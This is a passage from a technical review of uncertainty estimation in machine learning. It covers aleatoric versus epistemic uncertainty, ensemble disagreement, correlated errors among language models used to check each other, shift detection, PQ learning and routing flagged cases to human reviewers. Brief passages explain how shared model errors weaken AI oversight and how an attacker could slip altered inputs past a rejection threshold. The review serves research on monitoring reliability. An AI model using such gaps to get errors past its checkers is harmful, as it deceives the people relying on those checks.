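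Formability might also detect a rule that the prior makes improbable. In the earlier case where "sun" has a posterior probability of 99% and "tank" 1%, labelling a cloudy tank positive raises the probability of "tank" from 0.01 to 1, so Φ is 0.99, though the variance is only about 0.01. Zargarbashi and colleagues' measure is the variance, so it would give this picture a low score. Under a very flexible class, however, Φ alone would give almost every picture a high score.

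In a test with artificial data, the researchers moved clusters of points together, which reduced ignorance at the centre and increased noise. The formability measure fell, as it should, while the entropy of a single model's probabilities did not change. On images and networks of linked documents, the formability measure was often about as good as the best existing methods at predicting errors, although a related measure was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The method requires refitting the model for every label of every new input, which took too much computation for language models, so the researchers used only a rough approximation for them.

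Other recent work builds the distinction into the prediction itself. *CREDO* (2026) divides the width of an interval into noise, ignorance and a margin for calibration, but it handles numerical predictions, not classes. For classification, *CLEAR* (2025) describes a method by Javanmardi and colleagues that guarantees coverage for each individual input. It requires a set of probability distributions that is certain to include the true one, and such a set is not available in real applications.

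## Can missing evidence be told apart from cases with no clear answer?

A detector may assign a 50% chance of "tank" both to a photograph of a tank on a cloudy day and to a blurred photograph that divides annotators evenly. The uncertainty about the first is epistemic, because a label would remove it. The uncertainty about the second is aleatoric and would remain even with more labels. Most of the methods described so far produce a single signal for both cases, but the Bayesian ones are meant to separate them.

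A learner that treats noise as missing evidence keeps spending money on labels for blurred pictures. If it instead treats missing evidence as noise, it leaves its prediction at 50% and never requests the label that would correct it.

Unclear cases also call for different responses. If a photograph is blurred, the detector's owner can accept that annotators disagree and act on the odds, or take a sharper photograph. But annotators may also see an object clearly and disagree about whether it counts, as they might with a burnt-out hull that has lost its turret. The owner can then refine the concept by deciding whether such hulls count, and annotators who know the decision will agree. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only while the picture and the question stay the same.

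Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define the two kinds by comparing a prediction with the truth. For the tank detector, let p*(y) be the share of careful annotators who would give a picture the label y, and let p(y) be the model's probability for that label. The expected log loss of the prediction is

Σ p*(y) · log₂(1/p(y)) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The entropy H(p*) is the aleatoric part, the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term, KL(p* ‖ p), is the epistemic part, the extra loss from not knowing p*. For a cloudy tank that every annotator would recognise, a 50% prediction has an aleatoric part of 0 and an epistemic part of 1 bit. For the blurred photograph, the same prediction has an aleatoric part of 1 bit and an epistemic part of 0.

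Nothing calculated from the 50% alone can distinguish these cases. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any prediction over K labels, because the epistemic part could be zero under one possible true label distribution and at least log K under another. Distinguishing the cases requires more information, such as the predictions of rival models or more than one label per picture.

### Human disagreement as a yardstick

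Testing such a method requires pictures for which p* is known, at least roughly. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced a dataset of such pictures, CIFAR-10H, in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They recruited 2,571 people online, and each sorted 200 of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10 into its ten categories. After excluding 14 people who did badly on obvious pictures, they had 511,400 judgments, about 51 per photograph. For a photograph that splits people evenly between two categories, that gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, which helped produce ambiguous cases, because people rarely disagree about sharp pictures of distinct objects.

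The disagreement among human labelers was useful for training. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on the full spread of human labels and compared them with networks trained on a single label per photograph. Using the full spread raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a less familiar collection in which, for example, gazelles counted as deer. These gains are small, but the networks also became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

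Human disagreement has limits as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. An expert on birds might settle a case that divides the public, and a mistake that everybody makes looks like certainty. But human disagreement provides a standard that doesn't depend on any model.

Most datasets contain too few unclear cases to provide even that, because the people who compile them throw such cases out. Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, describe how this happened with two standard collections. The annotators of CIFAR-10 had instructions that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and the dataset's creator then checked every label himself. For ImageNet, several online workers had to agree on a picture's class. Wang and Aitchison model this as a rule that S independent annotators must all give the same label:

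P(picture dropped) = 1 − Σ p*(y)^S

With three annotators and two labels, the rule drops 75% of pictures on which annotators in general would split evenly, and 27% of those that nine in ten would call a tank. Pictures of the second kind that are kept are labeled "tank" 99.9% of the time, so almost none of the disagreement about them remains in the data. A network trained on the remaining pictures has little chance to learn what an unclear case looks like.

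The screening of CIFAR-10 cannot have been complete. Peterson and colleagues chose the dataset partly because, unlike more carefully curated collections, it still contained examples close to the boundary between categories.

Wang and Aitchison tried putting unclear cases back into the training data. They did not have the discarded pictures, so they used unlabelled pictures from elsewhere and trained a Bayesian network on the assumption that annotators would disagree about them. They then compared the network's uncertainty about CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten categories. The network was more uncertain about the house number in 97% of comparisons, against 90% for an ordinary Bayesian network and 93% for a non-Bayesian method that used the same extra pictures.

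They count this kind of uncertainty as aleatoric. If someone must label a photograph of a radio as either a cat or a dog, more evidence about the radio will not help, because the question has no right answer. A system that ignored aleatoric uncertainty to focus on gaps in its evidence could therefore fail to flag the photograph.

### Two estimates that rise and fall together

Bayesian methods and ensembles usually separate the two kinds of uncertainty with the entropy decomposition. They treat the models' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty (no clear answer) and the models' disagreement as epistemic uncertainty (missing evidence). Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether the two estimates measure different things. They ranked ImageNet pictures by each estimate and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are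 identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

For the twelve methods that allow the decomposition, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, the correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. An active learner would therefore choose many of the same pictures for labelling whichever estimate it used.

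Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable, because the kinds of picture that people label differently are also rarer in ImageNet, so models learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. One likely reason for the rest is that disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can never exceed the total entropy. If every network gives the same label a probability near 1, both estimates must be small, and both can be larger when the probabilities are less extreme.

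Mucsányi and colleagues also compared the estimates with human disagreement. Even when they chose the best way to turn each method's output into a single number, the rank correlation was only 0.37 to 0.46 for nearly all the methods.

They found a promising combination in a measure of a picture's distance from the training data and the uncertainty of an ordinary network. The distance measure was the best at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones, was unrelated to human disagreement, and had a correlation of only 0.15 with the network's uncertainty. However, it had trained on corruptions of exactly the strength used in the test, and its lead disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger. Corrupting a photograph can also make it harder for people to label, so the test does not isolate ignorance very well.

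These results do not refute the mathematics of the decomposition. If the rival models represent the rules that the data do not rule out, disagreement between them shows where a label would help. The networks that researchers can train in practice evidently do not represent those rules well enough.

### Asking two people instead of one

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) get the missing information from annotators by collecting two independent labels for each training input. They train a model to predict both labels, and let it see the first when it predicts the second. If seeing the first label changes the second prediction, the model had not already learned p*, just as a student in an exam benefits from a neighbour's answer only if they don't already know the material.

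Suppose a model cannot tell certain pictures apart, so it makes the same prediction for all of them. For any one picture, let p* be the probability that an annotator answers "tank". Two annotators who work independently both answer "tank" with probability p*². Across the group, the share of pairs with two "tank" answers is the average of p*². Subtracting the square of the average p* leaves the variance:

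P(both "tank") − P("tank")² = Var(p*)

The variance is zero if all the pictures have the same p*, and the model's prediction is then right for each of them. Otherwise, it measures how far the pictures' p* values are from the prediction they share. The table shows three groups for which the model predicts 50%.

| Pictures that the model cannot tell apart | Both annotators answer "tank" | Second answers "tank" if the first did | Variance of p* |
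|---|---|---|---|
| All blurred, with p* = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half with p* = 0.9 and half with p* = 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Half clear tanks and half clear forests | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The middle row has the same figures as the earlier formability example. In that example, the variance described competing models and was only as reliable as the list of those models. Here it describes the pictures themselves, so the method does not have to assume that any model in the class is right.

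The method assumes that the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated. Johnson and colleagues prove that, if they are, the calculated variance equals the average squared error of the model's probabilities. For example, at least 95% of pictures with a calculated variance of 0.0005 have a p* within 0.1 of the prediction.

In a test on CIFAR-10H, the best version of the pair method estimated its squared error at 0.054, close to the actual 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks classified the photographs just as accurately but estimated its error at 0.014 when it was 0.053. Johnson and colleagues then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each photograph. The pair method's estimate rose to 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150. The ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014, although its error had nearly tripled to 0.148.

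This is strong evidence that two labels per picture can separate ignorance from noise when the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. However, a second label does not solve the cloudy tank problem. If two annotators label every sunny tank and every cloudy forest, each pair of labels agrees, and a model that has learned to detect sun instead of tanks will confidently predict "no tank" twice for a cloudy tank. Its prediction of the second answer hardly changes given the first, so the calculated variance is close to zero.

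The annotators must also work independently. If they confer about blurred pictures and always give the same answer, their labels will look like the last row of the table. The model will then appear to lack knowledge that the annotators have, even though they cannot tell what the pictures show either.

The simplest way to check a picture that another method has flagged is to show it to several people. Two people will agree about an evenly split picture half the time by chance, but five will all agree only one time in 16.

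In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to any number k of independent labels per input. Their example is a model that predicts a 50% chance that an X-ray shows a bone that needs a cast. If all the scans with this prediction are ambiguous, two doctors will disagree about half of them. If half the scans clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, two doctors will always agree. With only one label per scan, both situations produce the same mixture of labels, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

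Ahdritz and colleagues use a predictor that outputs a distribution over possible values of p*, such as "0 for half of these scans and 1 for the other half". It is *higher-order calibrated* if the scans that receive this output do divide that way. They prove that, for such a predictor, the aleatoric part of the entropy decomposition is the average entropy of p* over all inputs that receive the same output, and the epistemic part is the average divergence of those inputs' values of p* from their mean. The result assumes nothing about the data, and a developer can use it to test an existing ensemble or Bayesian network.

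More than two labels per picture help because groups with different mixes of p* can have the same variance. Suppose half the pictures in one group have a p* of 0.3 and half have 0.7. In another group, 84% are evenly split, 8% are clear tanks and 8% are clear forests. In both groups, p* has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. Two annotators agree on 58% of the pictures in either group, and three agree on 37%. A difference first appears with four annotators, who all agree on 24.8% of the first group and 26.5% of the second.

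Ahdritz and colleagues show that the error from using only k labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but the number of examples their procedure needs grows like the number of classes to the power k. With ten classes, going from two labels to four multiplies the number of examples needed by 100. Two labels are enough if the developer measures noise by the chance that two annotators disagree, rather than by entropy, the usual measure.

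Some tasks do not allow even two independent labels per input. A patient's illness, for example, takes its course only once. Where a second label is possible, the guarantee still covers only the average of a group, so it is possible to learn that 16% of the pictures with a prediction of 50% are clear cases, but not which ones.

### Questions with several right answers

Language models add a further difficulty because they can word the same answer in many ways. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy* in 2023 to address this. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and measures uncertainty as the entropy of the groups. Researchers have tested such measures mostly on questions with one right answer.

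Tomov and colleagues explain why the measure works on those questions. If only one answer is right, the aleatoric part is zero, so any spread in the model's answers must come from ignorance. For example, if no group has a probability above 60%, the right answer has at most 60%, so the epistemic part is at least 0.74 bits. But the argument fails for questions like which drug to take for type 2 diabetes, because several drugs are reasonable. A model may know the subject well and still divide its answers among them, or know it poorly and always name the same one.

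To test this, they estimated the true distribution of answers to each question from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's keywords. They then measured how often a method ranked the question with the larger epistemic part higher; guessing would score 50%. On single-answer questions, semantic entropy scored between 73% and 91%, depending on the language model. On two sets of questions with several answers, it scored 52% to 59% and 57% to 67%. Disagreement among three different language models also scored lower on questions with several answers, falling from at least 85% to between 50% and 60%.

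These figures probably overstate the practical problem. A model that always answers "heat" when asked to name one part of the fire triangle is always right, but Tomov and colleagues count it as largely ignorant because Wikipedia mentions fuel and oxygen about as often.

One of their proofs against ensembles has a similar weakness. It uses an ensemble in which each model gives a different answer with complete certainty but the average happens to match the truth, so disagreement is high while the measured ignorance is zero. But each model is still wrong, and further labels would show that.

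Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoided the first problem by accepting any valid answer as correct. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another has several and asks for any one of them, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The last leaves out so much context that the only good response is to ask what the user means. They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five language models by withholding the most uncertain answers first. They scored each measure on how well it ordered the answers, with 1 for the best possible order and 0 for no better than chance.

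| Measure | Questions with one right answer | Questions with several right answers | One-answer questions mixed with unclear ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Semantic density, which also uses the model's probabilities | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| The model's own statement of its confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 measures did worse on both of the harder sets but remained well above chance. This evidence supports a substantial loss of reliability more clearly than the near-total collapse that Tomov and colleagues report. GPT-4.1 was the strongest model in either comparison. Newer models have overtaken it, so the exact scores may be out of date. The proof that epistemic uncertainty cannot be identified from a single prediction applies to models of any size.

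Goloburda and colleagues also argue that the division into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty fits language poorly. A question with several right answers contains no noise, and a vague question stops being uncertain once the user explains it. They prefer to separate the causes of uncertainty by how the model should respond. A model that lacks knowledge should abstain or look the answer up, a model facing a vague question should ask for clarification, and a model with several good answers can give one of them. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a separate signal for ambiguity helps to predict a language model's errors, but training its models requires examples already labeled as ambiguous or clear.

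Pair prediction may offer a way to separate these causes during training. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number" or "Sure, that's six". Any particular sentence has a low probability because there are so many true things to write, so they divide its probability by its probability after the model has seen the same sentence as somebody else's answer. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, the probability of "Sure, that's six" rose from 0.8% to 3.2% after the model had seen it, a ratio of about 0.25. If the model had learned the digit, seeing the first answer would have barely changed the probability, and the ratio would have been close to 1.

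The model gave more answers, with fewer false ones, when it withheld statements whose ratio was far from 1 than when it withheld them by probability or by grouping similar answers. A calibrated model would not produce ratios far above 1, but this one occasionally did, mostly for malformed sentences. The result shows that the method can work on text, but the model had only 19 million parameters and its task was artificial, so the method may not work for a large general-purpose model.

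## What happens when all the models agree and are wrong?

Comparing models cannot reveal an error that all of them make, as the ensemble of identical "sun" detectors showed. How much this matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes.

### Why disagreement often matches the error rate

The best evidence for trusting disagreement between models as a sign of error comes from ordinary test data. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same pictures with the same settings, changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples. They counted how often the two networks disagreed about new pictures, which requires no labels. If each network is wrong on a share e of the pictures, the two could disagree on any share from 0 to 2e, but in practice they disagreed on about e.

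Networks trained from different starting weights on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures misclassified 33.7% of new pictures on average, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7%. The two rates were nearly as close on other datasets, and disagreement also tracked the small changes in error caused by altering a network's width or depth.

Jiang and colleagues explain this by calibration. If a share q of the networks would call a picture "tank", two networks picked at random disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q), as in query by committee. If the ensemble is calibrated, a share q of all such pictures really are tanks. A share 1 − q of the networks are wrong about each tank, and a share q are wrong about each of the other pictures, so the average error is also 2q(1 − q). When q is 0.8, the disagreement and the error are both 32%.

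When q is 1, calibration requires all the pictures to be of tanks. The theorem therefore assumes that unanimous networks are never wrong, so it cannot be evidence for that claim.

Even when the disagreement rate between two networks matches their error rate, comparing their predictions can miss many errors. Suppose there are two labels, each network errs on 10% of inputs, and the networks disagree on 10%. Then each network is wrong alone on 5% of inputs, and both are wrong on another 5%. Flagging disagreements would miss half of each network's errors.

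Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Estimating the error on new data without labels requires knowing that the ensemble is calibrated on that data, but checking this takes labels, which a developer could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels as a gap in their method. Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 networks and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, on CIFAR-10 and on a collection that added pictures from another source. They concede that the error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, so the relationship is real on this kind of data, though calibration does not fully explain it.

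### When the inputs change or someone attacks

Distribution shift weakens the relationship between disagreement and error but doesn't always destroy it. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks with general pretraining, disagreement roughly matched error in all but three combinations: training on photographs and testing on cartoons, training on photographs and testing on sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

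*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) cites a large 2019 comparison by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues. Deep ensembles generally gave the best estimates of uncertainty, but every method's estimates got steadily worse as the inputs moved further from the training data. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) compares three existing ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs. These were accurate on average, but they usually overestimated accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy was lower, which is when a developer would most need a warning.

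An attacker can deliberately look for errors that models share. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that when a tiny change to a picture fools one network, it often fools others too, including networks trained on different pictures. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, find a change that fools it, and try the changed picture on a system whose models are secret. If the change fools every model in an ensemble and there are only two labels, the models all give the same wrong answer. Retraining with new random seeds helps protect against errors that arise by chance in training, but it isn't designed to stop an attacker who searches for errors that persist after retraining.

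### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another, on the assumption that models from different developers make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

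More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this, because two good models that both give the true answer would both be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so models can be expected to agree more often than if they picked wrong answers at random.

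*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree just because both are right, so the measure uses the same correction for chance as RAD and calculates the chance level from the models' accuracy.

Suppose two models each get 80% of ten-option questions right. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/9, or about 64%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.3. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

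Studies also find shared errors outside these leaderboards. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three developers on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In a small test of fact-checking, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large judge from Alibaba's Qwen family had more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. A developer who wants an independent checker is better off measuring the overlap in errors on labelled examples than relying on the brand.

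Shared errors do less damage to flagging disagreements than to majority voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, while the best model was wrong on 9.5%, so another model answered correctly on at least 83% of the questions the best model got wrong. A rule that flags any disagreement would have caught those errors, but it would also have flagged every question that only the weakest model got wrong, leaving many questions for someone to review.

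Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a weaker check. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 further answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and separated the errors the model repeated every time from the inconsistent ones. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but just as many repeated errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy distinguished inconsistent errors from correct answers in 82% to 92% of comparisons, but distinguished repeated errors from correct answers in only 36% to 54%, which is no better than guessing.

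A second model helped, because when one Qwen model repeated an error every time, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. This is compatible with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, since their figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from. The Llama model could answer freely and was often right.

Whether disagreement will shrink further as models improve is unsettled. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that larger Qwen models gave more consistent answers when the wording of a question changed, though they were still considerably unstable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a more mixed pattern. They divided a model's error into two parts:

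error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains when a model's answers are averaged over many attempts, and variance is the scatter around that average. Repeated sampling can reveal only the variance. As Qwen models grew, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Longer reasoning was also associated with more variance, including in Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both strong models in 2025 that have since been surpassed.

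So repeated sampling may remain useful for long, difficult tasks while it stops working on easy ones. But these results concern one model's attempts at the same question. Studies that compare different models mostly find that their errors are becoming more similar.

### Training models to contradict the classifier

If independently trained models all make the same error, a developer can train new models to contradict the shared answer. DivDis and D-BAT do this to find a better classifier. Other researchers do it to test whether an existing classifier can be trusted on a new batch of inputs.

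Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, start with a trained classifier and an unlabelled batch that mixes familiar and new kinds of picture. They make several copies of the classifier and train each one to give the whole batch a different arbitrary label, such as "cat" for one copy and "truck" for another. Each copy also continues to train on the original labelled pictures, which contradict the arbitrary label for the familiar kinds but not for the new ones. The copies therefore learn the arbitrary label for the new kinds first, and training stops before they learn it for the familiar ones. As a result, the copies disagree mainly about the new kinds.

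In one test, the classifier had learned five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The method gave a picture from an unknown class a higher disagreement score than a picture from a familiar class in 89% of comparisons, while an ordinary ensemble did so in 80%. Training must stop at the right time, because copies that train for too long disagree about everything.

The *Detectron*, which Ginsberg and colleagues designed, tests a whole batch for a harmful shift:

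1. Take the classifier in use, its labelled training data, an unlabelled batch from the field, and a second batch of unseen inputs from the training source.
2. Train a new classifier of the same type to fit the training labels and to contradict the original classifier on the field batch.
3. Train another in the same way, but only to contradict the original on field inputs where no earlier one has succeeded. Repeat this several times.
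4. Calculate the share of the field batch on which at least one new classifier contradicts the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the second batch, which gives a baseline.
6. Report a shift if the share for the field batch is significantly higher than the baseline.

Step 2 must not let the new classifiers give up accuracy on the training labels to contradict the original on more field inputs. If the field batch has m inputs, each contradiction therefore gets a weight of 1/(m + 1), while each training example gets a weight of 1. With ten field inputs, contradicting the original on all ten has a total weight of 10/11, which is less than the weight of one training example.

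A flexible network can contradict the original classifier on almost any picture, familiar or not, so a high share in step 4 means little by itself. The test therefore uses only the difference between that share and the baseline.

Suppose the original tank detector has learned "sun", and the new classifiers learn "tank". They then contradict it on about one in ten field pictures but on no pictures from the training source. One contradiction in a batch of ten could easily be chance, but ten in a batch of 100 could not. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the Detectron did better than existing tests on images and tables of data, particularly with as few as ten inputs. Detecting a shift that affects only a tenth of the inputs takes more than that.

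Rosenfeld and Garg turn the same idea into a bound on the error rate. They call the new classifier a *critic*, and define the *disagreement discrepancy* between a classifier h and a critic h′ as

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement in use − disagreement on the training source

If the critic were the correct rule, the two disagreements would be h's error rates in use and on the training source, and Δ would be the exact rise in error. Nobody has the correct rule, so the developer trains the critic to make Δ as large as possible and, as with D-BAT, assumes that the correct rule would not make it larger. With n labelled examples from the training source and m unlabelled ones from the field, the following then holds with probability 1 − δ:

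error in use ≤ measured error on the training source + measured Δ + √((n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

For the "sun" detector, the measured error on the training source is zero. A critic that has learned "tank" gives a Δ of 10%. With 10,000 examples of each kind and a δ of 1%, the last term is 3.4%, so the bound is 13.4%, compared with a true error of 10%. A hundred networks that had all learned "sun" would never disagree, so an error estimate based on their disagreement would be zero.

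The assumption is weaker than realizability, because the class of critics need not contain the correct rule, only one that contradicts h at least as much as the correct rule does. Rosenfeld and Garg found that the bound held in nearly every test, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. But their critics are linear rules on the features the network has already learned. If simplicity bias has left the network with features that describe only the light, no such critic can tell a cloudy tank from a cloudy forest. Every critic that fits the training labels then agrees with "sun" everywhere, and the bound is far too low. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that networks usually learn more than this, and note that no method can bound the error under distribution shift without some assumption.

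### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser proved a guarantee that makes no assumption about how the inputs have changed. They call their framework *PQ learning*, where P is the source of the training data and Q is any source of inputs in use. The learner sees labelled examples from P and a batch of unlabelled inputs from Q, and it may refuse to classify any input. As Ginsberg and colleagues summarise it, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

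rejection rate on P + error rate on Q ≤ ε

The classifier therefore gives an answer for nearly all familiar inputs, and nearly all its answers on unfamiliar ones are right. It may reject any number of inputs from Q, and no guarantee could limit that number, because Q may not overlap with P at all.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first finds a rule h that fits all the training labels. It then searches for another rule that also fits them but contradicts h on as much of the batch as possible, rejects the inputs where the two differ, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no rule that fits the training data contradicts h on more than a small share s of the batch.

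Both rates are provably low. The correct rule fits the training labels, so the search considers it. If h were still wrong on more than s of the batch, the correct rule would differ from h there and the search would have continued. Each round rejects more than s of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/s rounds. Every rival rule agrees with h on the whole training set, so with enough training data each one differs from h on at most a tiny share η of new inputs from P. Together, the rival rules reject at most η/s of those inputs. The two rates therefore add up to at most s + η/s, which is smallest when s = √η. If η is 0.01%, the best s is 1% and the sum is at most 2%.

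Comparing retrained networks relies on chance to produce one that disagrees. This method searches for a disagreeing model directly, so even if a hundred retrained tank detectors had all learned "sun", it would still find "tank" and reject the cloudy tanks.

The proof requires strong assumptions, namely realizability, labels without mistakes, and only two classes. It also requires an *oracle*, a procedure that always finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. Finding that rule is computationally hard in general. To make sure that rival rules agree with the training labels, Rejectron gives the oracle one copy of the training set for each example in it, so 10,000 training pictures become 100 million.

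The Detectron builds on this method and is more efficient. It replaces all the copies with a weight of 1/(m + 1), and its loss function extends the method to any number of classes. Ginsberg and colleagues describe the result as a practical PQ learner, but ordinary training is not a perfect oracle and can miss a rival rule that exists, so failing to find one does not prove that there is none.

PQ learning is attractive for security because Q can be whatever an attacker chooses. An attacker who sends only cloudy tanks cannot get many of them past the detector, but can make it reject everything, so the defender needs enough people to handle the rejected pictures. The guarantee also limits only the rate of mistakes. With s at 1% and batches of 1,000 pictures, an attacker who hides one altered picture in each batch stays well below the threshold, and the search may stop without rejecting it. Lowering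 s enough to catch a single picture means rejecting more of the familiar pictures or collecting far more training data. The learner also has to wait for a batch before it answers. This would probably be acceptable for a hospital reviewing a week's scans, but not for a self-driving car.

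## Do flagged cases help the people who oversee the system?

Rejecting a case helps only if somebody then handles it well. Taylor's talk for MIRI gives the usual argument that this will happen. A classifier is relatively likely to be wrong about inputs whose labels its training data do not settle. If it flags those inputs, people can check them instead of a random sample. Their answers then become new training data that cover what the original examples left out. In the tank example, the labels for one tank on a cloudy day and one forest on a sunny day filled that gap.

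The argument depends on the person knowing the answer, having time to look, and judging the case without being swayed by the machine, and any of these conditions can fail. A doctor may be no more able than the classifier to decide a case if nobody has run the decisive test. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which concerns language models in medicine, therefore distinguishes asking for more information about the patient from handing the case to a clinician. Flags about trivia, such as Soares's questions about the wind, also don't help the person.

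### How many cases reach the reviewers

Suppose a system classifies 10,000 cases a day and 2% of them, or 200, are underdetermined. A detector scores each case and flags those above a threshold. At one threshold, it flags 90% of the underdetermined cases (its hit rate) and 5% of the other 9,800 (its false-alarm rate). Reviewers receive 670 cases a day, of which 180 are underdetermined and 490 are false alarms. They never see the other 20 underdetermined cases. At two minutes each, the reviews take about 22 hours of work a day.

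The table shows the effect of moving the threshold. It assumes a good detector, whose scores for the two kinds of case follow bell curves of equal width, centered about 2.9 standard deviations apart. It also assumes that the classifier gets every settled case right and half of the underdetermined ones, so it would make 100 errors a day without review.

| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | Cases to review | Underdetermined cases missed | Errors a day if reviewers get 1% wrong | Errors a day if reviewers get 5% wrong |
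|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% and 1% | 244 | 54 | 29 | 39 |
| 90% and 5% | 670 | 20 | 17 | 44 |
| 98% and 20% | 2,156 | 4 | 24 | 110 |

Moving from the first threshold in the table to the second requires about 13 extra reviews for each extra underdetermined case caught, and moving from the second to the third requires 93. If reviewers get 5% of cases wrong, the third threshold is worse than having no reviewers, because most of their mistakes fall on cases that the classifier would have got right. The best threshold therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the detector. An owner who worries more about one disastrous error than about a hundred small ones might still choose the third threshold.

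If retraining on the reviewers' answers cuts the underdetermined cases from 200 a day to 20, the middle threshold will flag only 18 real cases a day but still produce 499 false alarms. Reviewers who find a real case in only one flag out of 29 may well stop looking carefully, so the threshold should rise as the classifier improves.

### Routing by risk and routing by uncertainty

Most of the evidence about routing cases to people comes from medicine. CoDoC, an early example that Google DeepMind (2023) published with Google Research, uses past cases to learn when a clinician's opinion is more reliable than a classifier's. On a large set of British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25%. With chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it improved results for only three of five commercial classifiers. DeepMind described these as "hypothetical medical settings", since CoDoC worked from stored records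 and no clinician received a case from it.

The largest recent trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national breast screening programme either to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

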